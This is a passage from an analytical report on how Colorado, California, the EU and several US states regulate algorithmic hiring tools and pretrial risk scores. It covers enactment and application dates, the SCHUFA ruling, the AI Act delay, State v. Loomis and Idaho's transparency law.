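| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | The main reasons, and how the system contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role |
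| Correction | A chance to correct wrong personal data | The same, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, as far as commercially reasonable |

The 2024 law already gave people notice, an explanation, correction and human review. The 2026 law keeps those four in altered form and drops most of the rest of the earlier law. The table therefore doesn't support the common description of the change as consumer rights replacing paperwork.

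Reasonable care is a flexible standard that a court applies after the fact, by asking whether a sensible company would have done more. The 2024 law made it more predictable by presuming that a company had met the standard if it had done the assessments and other listed tasks, including checking each system for discrimination at least once a year. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the assessments and the risk program if they met further conditions, but they still had to use reasonable care.

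Suppose a Denver employer uses a résumé ranker on 300 applications and rejects 280. Under the 2024 law, it would have had to assess the ranker for discrimination, tell applicants about it beforehand, and give each rejected person the main reasons. Under the 2026 law, no one has to check whether the ranker rejects women more often than men. The employer can notify applicants through a post on its careers page, and within 30 days it must describe the ranker's part in the decision to each of the 280. Any of them can then ask for a person to review the decision.

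Some of the changes favor applicants. The 2026 law requires human reviewers to have the authority to override the decision, to look at the underlying evidence and not to default to the software's output. On request, the employer must name the tool and its developer. Developers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, with fault divided between developer and deployer, and the law voids contract terms that would shift either one's share to the other. New York City's law puts no duty on vendors. Colorado's definition of a covered tool is also broader than New York's. It includes any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so an employer could not avoid the law by giving the software score exactly a third of the weight.

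By contrast, an employer with thousands of rejections could invoke the limits on human review. It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to reread an application, but the employer could argue that doing so is not commercially reasonable.

The 2026 law also changed the treatment of general chatbots, excluding a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A recruiter who pastes résumés into one anyway presumably intends to use it for such a decision, so the law would probably still cover the employer. The chatbot's developer would have few duties, if any, unless it learned of the use and had intended it.

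### The case for the change, and against it

Supporters of the replacement mainly point to the original law's cost to businesses. The June 2024 letter relayed businesses' fear that a broad definition of AI, combined with advance disclosure, would eliminate jobs and make it harder to raise money. TechNet, an industry group, worried that Colorado would become an island of regulation. By 2026 Rodriguez had moved partly toward their view, telling CBS News (2026) that his first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law shifts the focus from the technology to its outcomes.

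That last argument is hard to reconcile with the text, because the legislature removed the duty to look for discriminatory outcomes. The remaining provisions depend on the rejected applicant, who learns that software played a part in one decision but can't see how it treated the other 299 people. Disparate impact shows up only in the totals. Supporters can fairly reply that discrimination law still applies and that the required records may help someone who sues. But the new law doesn't require employers to record selection rates by group, so a person who sues may find that the employer never measured them.

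Critics also point to federal pressure. EPIC describes the Colorado law as a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, and notes that Polis backed a ten-year moratorium on them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure among the causes, along with the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own AI Act. The EU agreement came too late to explain much, since Rodriguez's bill was ready on May 1. With the lawsuit pending and the June deadline close, federal pressure may explain why lawmakers reached a deal in 13 days after failing to for two years. It cannot explain the decision to revise the law, which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez announced in 2024, 22 months before xAI sued.

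### Rules due on the day the law applies

The new law requires the attorney general to write rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties start. Weiser's department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. No final version is known as of December 5.

Business groups asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules' obligations start at least twelve months after the final text. The department has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind it. At the same hearing, a lawyer for EPIC argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

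A lenient start seems likely whoever wins that argument. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless no fix is possible or the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The earliest lawsuit over most violations would therefore come in March 2027. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. It also required a yearly report, starting in January 2028, on how many cases the department brings, so Colorado's first penalty should be easier to date than New York City's.

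### California's Civil Rights Council

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has banned job discrimination for decades, and the state's Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under it. On March 15, 2022, the council released a first draft applying those regulations to hiring software. It began formal rulemaking in May 2024 and adopted a final text in March 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the text on June 27, 2025, and the rules took effect on October 1, about three and a half years after the first draft.

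California's rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they apply to more systems than New York City's law does. They confirm that an employer breaks the law if such a system discriminates on a protected basis, including through disparate impact. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. They do not have to test for bias, but a court or agency can consider whether they did, how good and how recent the testing was, and what they did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test, because not testing can count against them, but the rules don't tell them how.

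Since the rules started to apply in October 2025, applicants have been able to file a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department or, after getting a notice from it, sue for damages. No penalty or judgment under the rules is known. The rules don't require employers to tell applicants that software was involved, so many people with a good claim may never learn they have one. Also in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have required notice and human review for automated decisions at work.

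### The privacy agency's rules

In November 2020, California voters overturned a state law on pretrial risk scores and approved Proposition 24, a privacy initiative. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions by July 1, 2022. The agency published its first draft on November 27, 2023, more than a year after that deadline, and started formal rulemaking a year later. The rules became final on September 23, 2025, and took legal effect on January 1, 2026, but the duties on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, uses "go into effect" for the 2027 date.

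The first draft covered software that merely assisted human decisions, but the final rules cover only software that fully or substantially replaces a person. To avoid the rules, Zweifel-Keegan explains, an employer needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter reads the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications would have trouble meeting this test, since nobody reviewed the other 950. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's law has no size limit.

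Before using the software, a covered business must tell people about it and explain what information affects the output and what role a human plays. If asked, it must explain how the software reached its output in that person's case. It must also let people opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. When hiring, an employer is exempt from the opt-out and appeal duty if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software works without unlawful discrimination. The agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, and applicants cannot sue under them.

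### Bargaining before and after enactment

The dates for the four texts are as follows.

| Field | Colorado 2024 law | Colorado 2026 law | California civil rights rules | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | April 10, 2024 | May 1, 2026 | March 15, 2022 | November 27, 2023 |
| Enactment | May 17, 2024 | May 14, 2026 | June 27, 2025 | September 23, 2025 |
| Application | June 30, 2026, on paper (earlier plan: February 1, 2026) | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
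| Completed rules | Never | Not yet | October 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Start of enforcement | Never, given the court's pause | Not yet | October 1, 2025 | Not yet |
| Current status | Replaced | Enacted but not yet applicable | In effect | Enacted but not yet applicable |

Colorado enacted its first law 13 months before the Civil Rights Council's rules became final, but the duties in its replacement law will start 15 months after the council's rules began to apply. The council's rules applied first because the council started two years earlier. The council took about three years and six months from first draft to application, and the privacy agency will have taken three years and one month. Colorado will have taken less time, two years and nearly nine months from its first bill, even with the postponement and the replacement.

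The clearer difference between the two states is when the bargaining happened. California's agencies had to publish drafts and take comments before anything became binding, and the privacy agency narrowed the scope of its rules during that process. Colorado's legislature passed a contested bill in 28 days and negotiated afterwards, while the duties were suspended. Changing an agency rule usually requires another round of notice and comment, but a legislature with enough votes can rewrite a statute in two weeks. The council's rules also gave opponents less to attack, because they mostly spelled out an old ban that nobody was proposing to repeal.

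Illinois's 2024 amendment, by contrast, took effect on the date its legislature had set. Five years of failed bills had given lenders and others time to raise objections. A few cases from three states cannot show how much of the difference came from the choice between legislation and agency rulemaking and how much came from politics. They do suggest that the passage of a hurried law is a poor guide to when anyone will have to obey it, especially when the governor asks for changes in the letter that accompanies the signing.

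## The European Union: automated decision rules since 1995 and the AI Act

A 1995 EU directive restricted hiring by computer, 23 years before Reuters reported on Amazon's résumé models. It gave people a right to refuse some decisions made by a machine alone, and a stronger version of that right applies today. There is little sign that either version has helped job applicants, partly because employers can usually point to a person somewhere in the process. The EU's AI Act deals with biased hiring software directly, but its main duties for that software won't apply until December 2, 2027.

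### A right to a human decision

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the idea behind the EU's automated decision rules to a French law of January 1978. That law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on any automated profile, and barred governments and private bodies from basing one solely on such a profile.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive told every EU country to grant a similar right. It covered a decision only if four conditions held:

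- someone, or some system, makes a decision about a person
- the decision has legal or other significant effects on that person
- it rests solely on automated processing
- the processing is meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work or creditworthiness

The drafters had hiring in mind. In 1992 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, explained an earlier draft with two examples: an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerized psychological test, and one who uses such software to rank applicants by personality alone. The Commission worried that because a computer's result looks objective, the person in charge might give it too much weight and stop exercising judgment.

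Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it collapsed if any one condition failed. The weakest condition was that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. He argued that a manager who merely signed off on the computer's result should not count as human involvement, but an applicant had no easy way to find out what the manager had done. Countries could also ban such decisions, as Belgium did, or leave it to each person to object, as Norway did. A rejected applicant who didn't know about the software could not object to it. Even a successful objection only obliged the employer to review the decision, and the employer could keep the same criteria.

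There was also an exception for contracts. An employer could hire someone based solely on a test score, because the applicant got what they had asked for. It could also reject someone based solely on a score if it provided safeguards, such as a chance for the applicant to give their side.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on May 25, 2018, and its Article 22 keeps the right. It allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede an EU law's articles, includes online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of a fully automated decision. In *The Right Not to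 Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) thought the new text was stronger as written but doubted that it would change much in practice.

### The SCHUFA case

The EU's highest court first ruled on Article 22 five and a half years after the article began to apply (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case involved SCHUFA, a private German company that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad explanation of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

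OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse on October 18, 2018, eight days after the Reuters story about Amazon. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice in October 2021. The Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, more than five years after her complaint, but the ruling didn't end her case.

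SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give them one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone, and found that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated profiling. Its effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also held that Article 22 applies as a prohibition without anyone having to invoke it, which removes the weakness in Norway's version of the old right.

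The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The reasoning seems to carry over to hiring. If a vendor scores applicants and the employer almost never interviews anyone below a cutoff, the vendor's score has the same role as SCHUFA's, even if the vendor calls it a recommendation. The case is harder when recruiters look at low scorers and sometimes interview them, because the Court's test is whether the employer "draws strongly" on the score, and the judges did not say how often a person must depart from it. Employers could also rely on one of the exceptions, most obviously by asking applicants for consent.

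### Why the AI Act covers hiring

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and for the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement in December 2023, within days of the SCHUFA ruling. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on July 12, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2, 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2, 2025. The duties for hiring software were due to apply on August 2, 2026.

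The Act sorts AI by use, banning some uses and imposing heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk. A hiring tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list, whether or not anyone has found bias in that particular tool. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, lawmakers included such systems because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* adds that AI used in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Credit scoring is also on the list, because a bad score can shut people out of loans and essential services. Tools for detecting financial fraud are not listed, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

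The Commission's page also sorts particular hiring tools:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Ranking résumés, scoring interview answers, background checks that produce a risk score, aiming job advertisements at chosen users |
| On the list but exempt | Confirming a professional license in an official register, scheduling interviews, organizing résumés in a searchable database |
| Not on the list | Flagging discriminatory wording in an advertisement, helping a candidate tailor a résumé |

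The résumé ranker in the Commission's example is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification. The classification depends on the purpose the maker intends. An employer can fall outside New York City's law by giving the software slightly less weight, but that would make no difference in the EU.

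Makers can still classify their own tools as exempt, for instance if a tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. They must document their reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission tried to drop the registration requirement in 2025, but the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the attempt failed. New York City's law has no equivalent requirement.

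### Duties on the maker and on the employer

The Act calls the maker of a tool its provider and the employer that uses it the deployer. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* summarizes the provider's duties, which outnumber the deployer's.

| Subject | Maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and data | Check the data for likely biases and correct them | Use relevant, representative input data, where it controls the input |
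| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Information | Give the employer instructions and the tool's limits | Tell workers, their representatives and applicants about the tool |
| Risk | Run a risk-management system and check conformity before sale | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and report serious problems |

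Under this division, the EU's duty to look for bias in the training data falls on the company that has the data, unlike New York City's audit requirement. The law can treat an employer as the maker if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. Foreign vendors cannot avoid these duties by staying abroad. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that the Act can reach an American company whose tool assesses candidates in the EU.

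In some respects the Act requires less than New York City's law. It doesn't make anyone calculate impact ratios or publish selection rates by group. Most makers of hiring tools will also check their own compliance, because among the listed high-risk uses, the Act currently requires an outside assessor only for biometric systems. National authorities can fine violators of the high-risk duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. Applicants will be able to complain to those authorities, but the Act doesn't give them a right to claim damages.

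### Sixteen more months

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act. Negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, 2026. The Parliament adopted it on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and the Official Journal published it on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on July 27. The regulation moved the duties for hiring tools to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028.

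The postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the AI Act itself. Companies still had little warning. On May 2, Compliance Kit, which sells compliance documents, was still advising readers in *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) to prepare for August. Negotiators reached a deal five days later. Employers and vendors that had followed such advice spent money early, while those that had counted on a delay benefited.

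The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite delays in issuing technical standards and other guidance, and in appointing national authorities. A harmonized standard turns a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into steps an engineer can follow, and a maker that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance. Without one, each maker has to guess what an authority will accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names standards as a reason for the delay.

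That is a real difficulty, especially for small vendors, but the duties were legally binding without the standards, and regulators could have started with the clearest violations. The point about national authorities is even weaker. Governments had until August 2, 2025, to appoint them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found a year later that only a limited number had notified the Commission of a contact point. The governments that missed this deadline then voted in the Council to postpone the deadline for companies.

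The Commission had proposed that the duties start after a transition period once standards were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. The Parliament and Council instead fixed the start at that latest date. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early.

Civil society groups opposed the plan. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organizations, was among those that published positions against it, according to Compliance Kit. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reports civil society warnings that the delay could substantially weaken AI governance at an important moment. Both are secondhand accounts on minor commercial sites, so they are better evidence that groups objected than of their exact arguments.

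The Act's exemption for older tools makes the objection stronger than the 16-month delay alone would. The high-risk duties don't cover a tool already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so the postponement also delayed the cutoff for this exemption. Under the recitals, one lawful sale before the cutoff exempts later copies of the same model.

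If a vendor first sells a résumé ranker in October 2027, a private employer could buy the same version in 2029, and neither company would have any high-risk duties. Under the original date, both would have had them from the start. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age. Vendors update their software often, so many private-sector tools may lose the exemption quickly. But it is unclear whether changes such as retraining a model on new résumés count as significant changes in its design, and vendors now have a reason to argue that they do not.

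The Omnibus did make it easier for employers to test for bias. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about race or health, which makes it hard to compare how a tool treats different groups. Since July 27, 2026, employers as well as makers may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though the new provision does not require them to. European employers therefore have some legal room to use the kind of race data whose absence undermined many of New York City's published audits.

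### What applicants can enforce today

Article 22 of the GDPR is the broadest rule specific to automated decisions that applicants can use now. National data protection authorities can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can sue for compensation. OQ's case shows how slow enforcement can be when an authority sides with the company.

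The AI Act also bans software that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the workplace as including recruitment, so a video interview tool that rated candidates' enthusiasm from their facial expressions would be illegal, while one that scored only the transcript probably would not be. Fines for this have been possible since August 2, 2025, but only in countries that have appointed an authority to impose them.

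Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists this among the duties already in force. The requirement covers a chatbot that interviews candidates but not a program that ranks their résumés without interacting with them.

It is also unclear whether the Act's right to an explanation applies to hiring yet. The Act gives people this right when an employer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the article that creates this right. On paper, the right has therefore applied since August 2, 2026, but an employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. No court is known to have settled the question.

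National laws may go further, because the Act lets countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text, shows. The EU-wide rules most specific to hiring software have these dates:

| Field | Fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Emotion recognition at work: ban | High-risk duties for hiring tools |
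|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | May 24, 2016 | August 1, 2024 | August 1, 2024 |
| Application | May 25, 2018 | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 (earlier plan: August 2, 2026) |
| Completed rules | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed in law, but standards are unfinished |
| Start of enforcement | May 25, 2018 | August 2, 2025, where an authority exists | Not yet |
| First penalty | None known for hiring | None known for hiring | Not yet |
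| Current status | In effect | In effect | Enacted but not yet applicable |

Article 22 addresses a different harm from biased hiring. An employer can satisfy it by having a recruiter genuinely review every rejection, even if the software that ranked the applicants favors men. Using it as the end date would also give the EU a negative lag, because it began to apply more than four months before the Amazon story. The end date for biased hiring software in the EU therefore has to come from the high-risk duties, and the case stays right-censored at least until December 2, 2027.

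## Pretrial risk scores: laws that required them and laws that limited them

American states passed many laws on pretrial risk scores in the years around ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, but a large share of them required courts to use the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) counts 14 states that, in 2017 alone, enacted laws "instituting or regulating" the tools or passed bills directing the development of a local one. That total includes both laws that spread the tools and laws that limit them. Only the laws that limit them can end the regulatory lag, so the two kinds need to be separated before the lag can be measured.

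New Jersey's legislature passed a law in 2014 to bring risk scores into every courtroom, and courts had to start using them statewide on January 1, 2017. That was 223 days after ProPublica's article, so the start date would look like one of the fastest responses anywhere if laws requiring scores were not separated from laws limiting them.

### New Jersey's reform

Under the old system, judges in New Jersey set bail from a schedule of suggested amounts, and people who couldn't pay stayed in jail. On one day in October 2012, 1,547 people, 12 percent of the county jail population, were in jail because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less, according to New Jersey Courts.

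Governor Chris Christie signed the replacement, the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L.2014, c.31* (2014), on August 11, 2014. Court staff must score every defendant whom police arrest on a warrant, and a judge must consider the score and the staff's recommendation before deciding on release, normally within 48 hours. A judge who departs from the recommendation must explain why in the release document, but a judge who follows it doesn't have to, which makes agreeing with the score a little easier than disagreeing.

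Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, measured what happened next. They took monthly figures from January 2009 to June 2016, projected the trend forward, and compared the projection with what the state recorded in 2017. The figures for people arrested around July 2017 were:

| | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
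|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| Booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% (could be chance) |
| Held 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16.0% |
| Held 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| Held 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

About as many people went to jail as before, but they got out much sooner. The number of people held on small bail has stayed low, with fewer than 100 on the day of each annual count from 2020 to 2024.

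The study does not show how much of this came from the score, because the same reform almost ended cash bail, set deadlines for hearings and trials, and let prosecutors ask for detention without bail. Police also made fewer arrests for minor offenses, which by itself would reduce the number of people held. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed the Public Safety Assessment, paid for the research, although the data came from the state's courts.

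Kentucky has required scores since 2011. According to Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, found only a trivial fall in the jail population there, along with more missed court dates and more pretrial crime. New Jersey's other changes therefore probably caused much of its larger decline.

The New Jersey law also sets a limit on recommendations for release, which "shall not be discriminatory based on race, ethnicity, gender, or socio-economic status". It doesn't define discriminatory or require a test. Each year the state's courts check whether people with higher scores get into more trouble. Among people released in 2023, 10.9 percent of those with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge, against 66.2 percent of those with the highest. The check shows that the score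 ranks people in the right order, but it doesn't compare error rates by race, which were the subject of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. When state lawmakers asked in 2026 how accurate the tool was, the New Jersey Judiciary didn't give figures by race either.

Black defendants made up about 54 percent of the jail population in 2012, 60 percent in 2021 and 55.9 percent in 2024, in a state where 15.2 percent of residents are Black. The reform reduced the number of people of every race in jail without reducing the disparity. Arrests and charges also affect those percentages, so they don't show whether the score contributed to the disparity.

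Officials can also alter a score's effect without changing the tool or the statute. New Jersey police consult the score when they choose between a summons, which lets the person go home, and a warrant, which means jail until a hearing. At the start of 2017, the attorney general's guidelines allowed officers to seek a warrant for anyone scoring 4 or higher on either scale. In May, the attorney general lowered the threshold to 3.

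### California's SB 10 and the voters

California tried to follow New Jersey. In August 2018, Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10, which would have abolished cash bail and required risk scores in all 58 counties. The bail industry then gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law until the vote.

While California's SB 10 was on hold, *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (Harris and Lofstrom 2020) estimated its effects. Counties would score at least 311,000 people a year, about 38 percent of everyone arrested. About 142,500 people booked for misdemeanors, who at the time either stayed in jail or got out after about two days, would probably go home within 12 hours. About 3,000 people booked for felonies, who had been getting out within hours, would instead wait up to 36 hours for a score. Counties would hold 49 percent of booked African Americans for scoring,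 compared with 37 percent of booked white and Latino people.

The bail industry opposed SB 10 because the law would have ended its business in the state. Sheriffs and prosecutors who opposed it argued that people released after arrest would commit more crimes. Civil rights groups wanted to end cash bail but objected to replacing it with mandatory risk scores. Because the scores rely on arrest records, requiring them would carry any bias in policing into every release decision. In 2018 a coalition of about 100 national civil rights groups had said courts should not use the scores before trial at all.

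Local News Matters reports that 27 academics objected to pretrial risk tools that treat any new arrest as a danger, saying they would label too many people a threat. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, long the leading advocate of the scores, wrote "We made a mistake" and withdrew its support.

The campaign against the law used this, warning on its website that algorithms might work for recommending songs and movies but were biased when it came to justice. *Determining Pretrial Detention by Algorithm* (Blount, 2021) calls the alliance between the bail industry and the civil rights groups an "unlikely marriage" and credits it with defeating the measure. Supporters replied that judges already used their own discretion and hid it behind a bail schedule, whereas with a score the public could at least see which judges ignored it.

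In November 2020, 56 percent of California voters rejected SB 10, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Because the law never took effect, it has an enactment date but no application date. The result doesn't show how many of those voters objected to algorithms and how many wanted to keep bail. The vote also didn't stop counties from using scores, which as many as 49 were already doing by 2019.

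### A warning label in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the first official answer to the problem of secret and possibly biased scores. It decided *State v. Loomis*, a sentencing case, on July 13, 2016, 51 days after ProPublica's report.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the formula weighed his answers. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information about him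 as an individual, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account.

The court ruled against him. He could check the facts that went into the score, it reasoned, because they came from public records and his own answers, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it restricted how judges may use the scores. A score cannot decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge who considers one must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, which cover these points:

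- the company keeps the method secret
- the score describes groups of people, not the individual
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

Wisconsin judges have to follow the ruling, and a defendant can appeal if one doesn't. But the protection is weak, because a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about a score doesn't learn whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The ruling is a case of old law applied to a new tool, since the court was interpreting the constitutional right to due process, and it concerns sentencing rather than release before trial. For both reasons it is left out of the main calculation, where it would make the lag look far too short.

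### Idaho: from proof of fairness to open records

Three years later, Idaho went further in limiting secrecy. Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative, had read about companies claiming trade secrets to keep defendants from examining their tools. He also knew of a plan, backed by the state Supreme Court, to replace the constitutional right to bail with detention based on risk scores.

His first draft, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), would have banned any pretrial tool until its users had shown it to be "free of bias". Formal testing had to show that the tool predicted successfully at the same rate for people inside and outside each protected class, and that its error rate was balanced between the two groups.

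The definition can be read in two ways, and neither works well. It may require that a high score be equally reliable for each group and that false alarms and misses also be equally common. No imperfect tool can meet all of those conditions where rearrest rates differ between groups, which is the mathematical problem behind the COMPAS dispute, so the bill would have been a ban in practice. Or it may require only that the tool be right equally often overall for each group. COMPAS would nearly have passed that test in Broward County, where, by ProPublica's figures, it was right for about 64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, even though it more often wrongly rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

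Legislators didn't get as far as that problem. According to Chaney, resistance was strongest when it emerged that the bill would eliminate the tools because they "could not be shown to be bias-free". KTVB's *Predicting risk* reports that Ada County, which includes Boise, had adopted its own eight-question score in February 2019, the month Chaney introduced the bill, and that a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union thought people took the bill as an attack on that score.

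Chaney wrote that he did not want to eliminate the tools, because better research might improve them. But MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* quotes him as saying that if removing bias meant removing the tools, "then maybe that's what needs to happen". He moved the Idaho House of Representatives' *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118*, which replaces the bill's whole operative text with a transparency law.

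| | First draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tool is free of bias | Required before any use | Not required |
| Validation report | Users must publish one | Records of any validation must be open |
| Data and documents behind the tool | Open to public inspection | Open, including policies on its use |
| Defendant's own score | No specific right | May review all calculations and data |
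| Trade secret claims | No defense in criminal cases | No defense in criminal or civil cases |

The final version is stronger on openness and gives defendants the right to see their own calculation, which Loomis had lacked. It sets no penalty, but defendants can enforce it by asking the judge to order disclosure. It doesn't let them stop a court from using a tool that turns out to be biased.

The transparency version met little resistance, mostly from an association of defense lawyers. Chaney had expected the makers of the tools to fight it, but John Arnold, speaking for Arnold Ventures, endorsed it, saying that the tools were "too important to be black boxes". He acknowledged that companies unable to protect their formulas might leave the field and suggested that philanthropy could supply the tools instead. His own foundation already did, so he had little to lose by supporting the law.

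EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* is dated March 28, 2019, but Chaney's article, published three days later, still describes the governor's signature as likely, perhaps because he wrote it earlier. The law's application date, July 1, 2019, is not in doubt and is the better one to use. The statute itself, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, is also more reliable than the summaries. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *State Laws on RATs*, a list compiled by opponents of risk assessment tools, wrongly gives the abandoned bias test, which would have been the country's strictest rule, as Idaho law.

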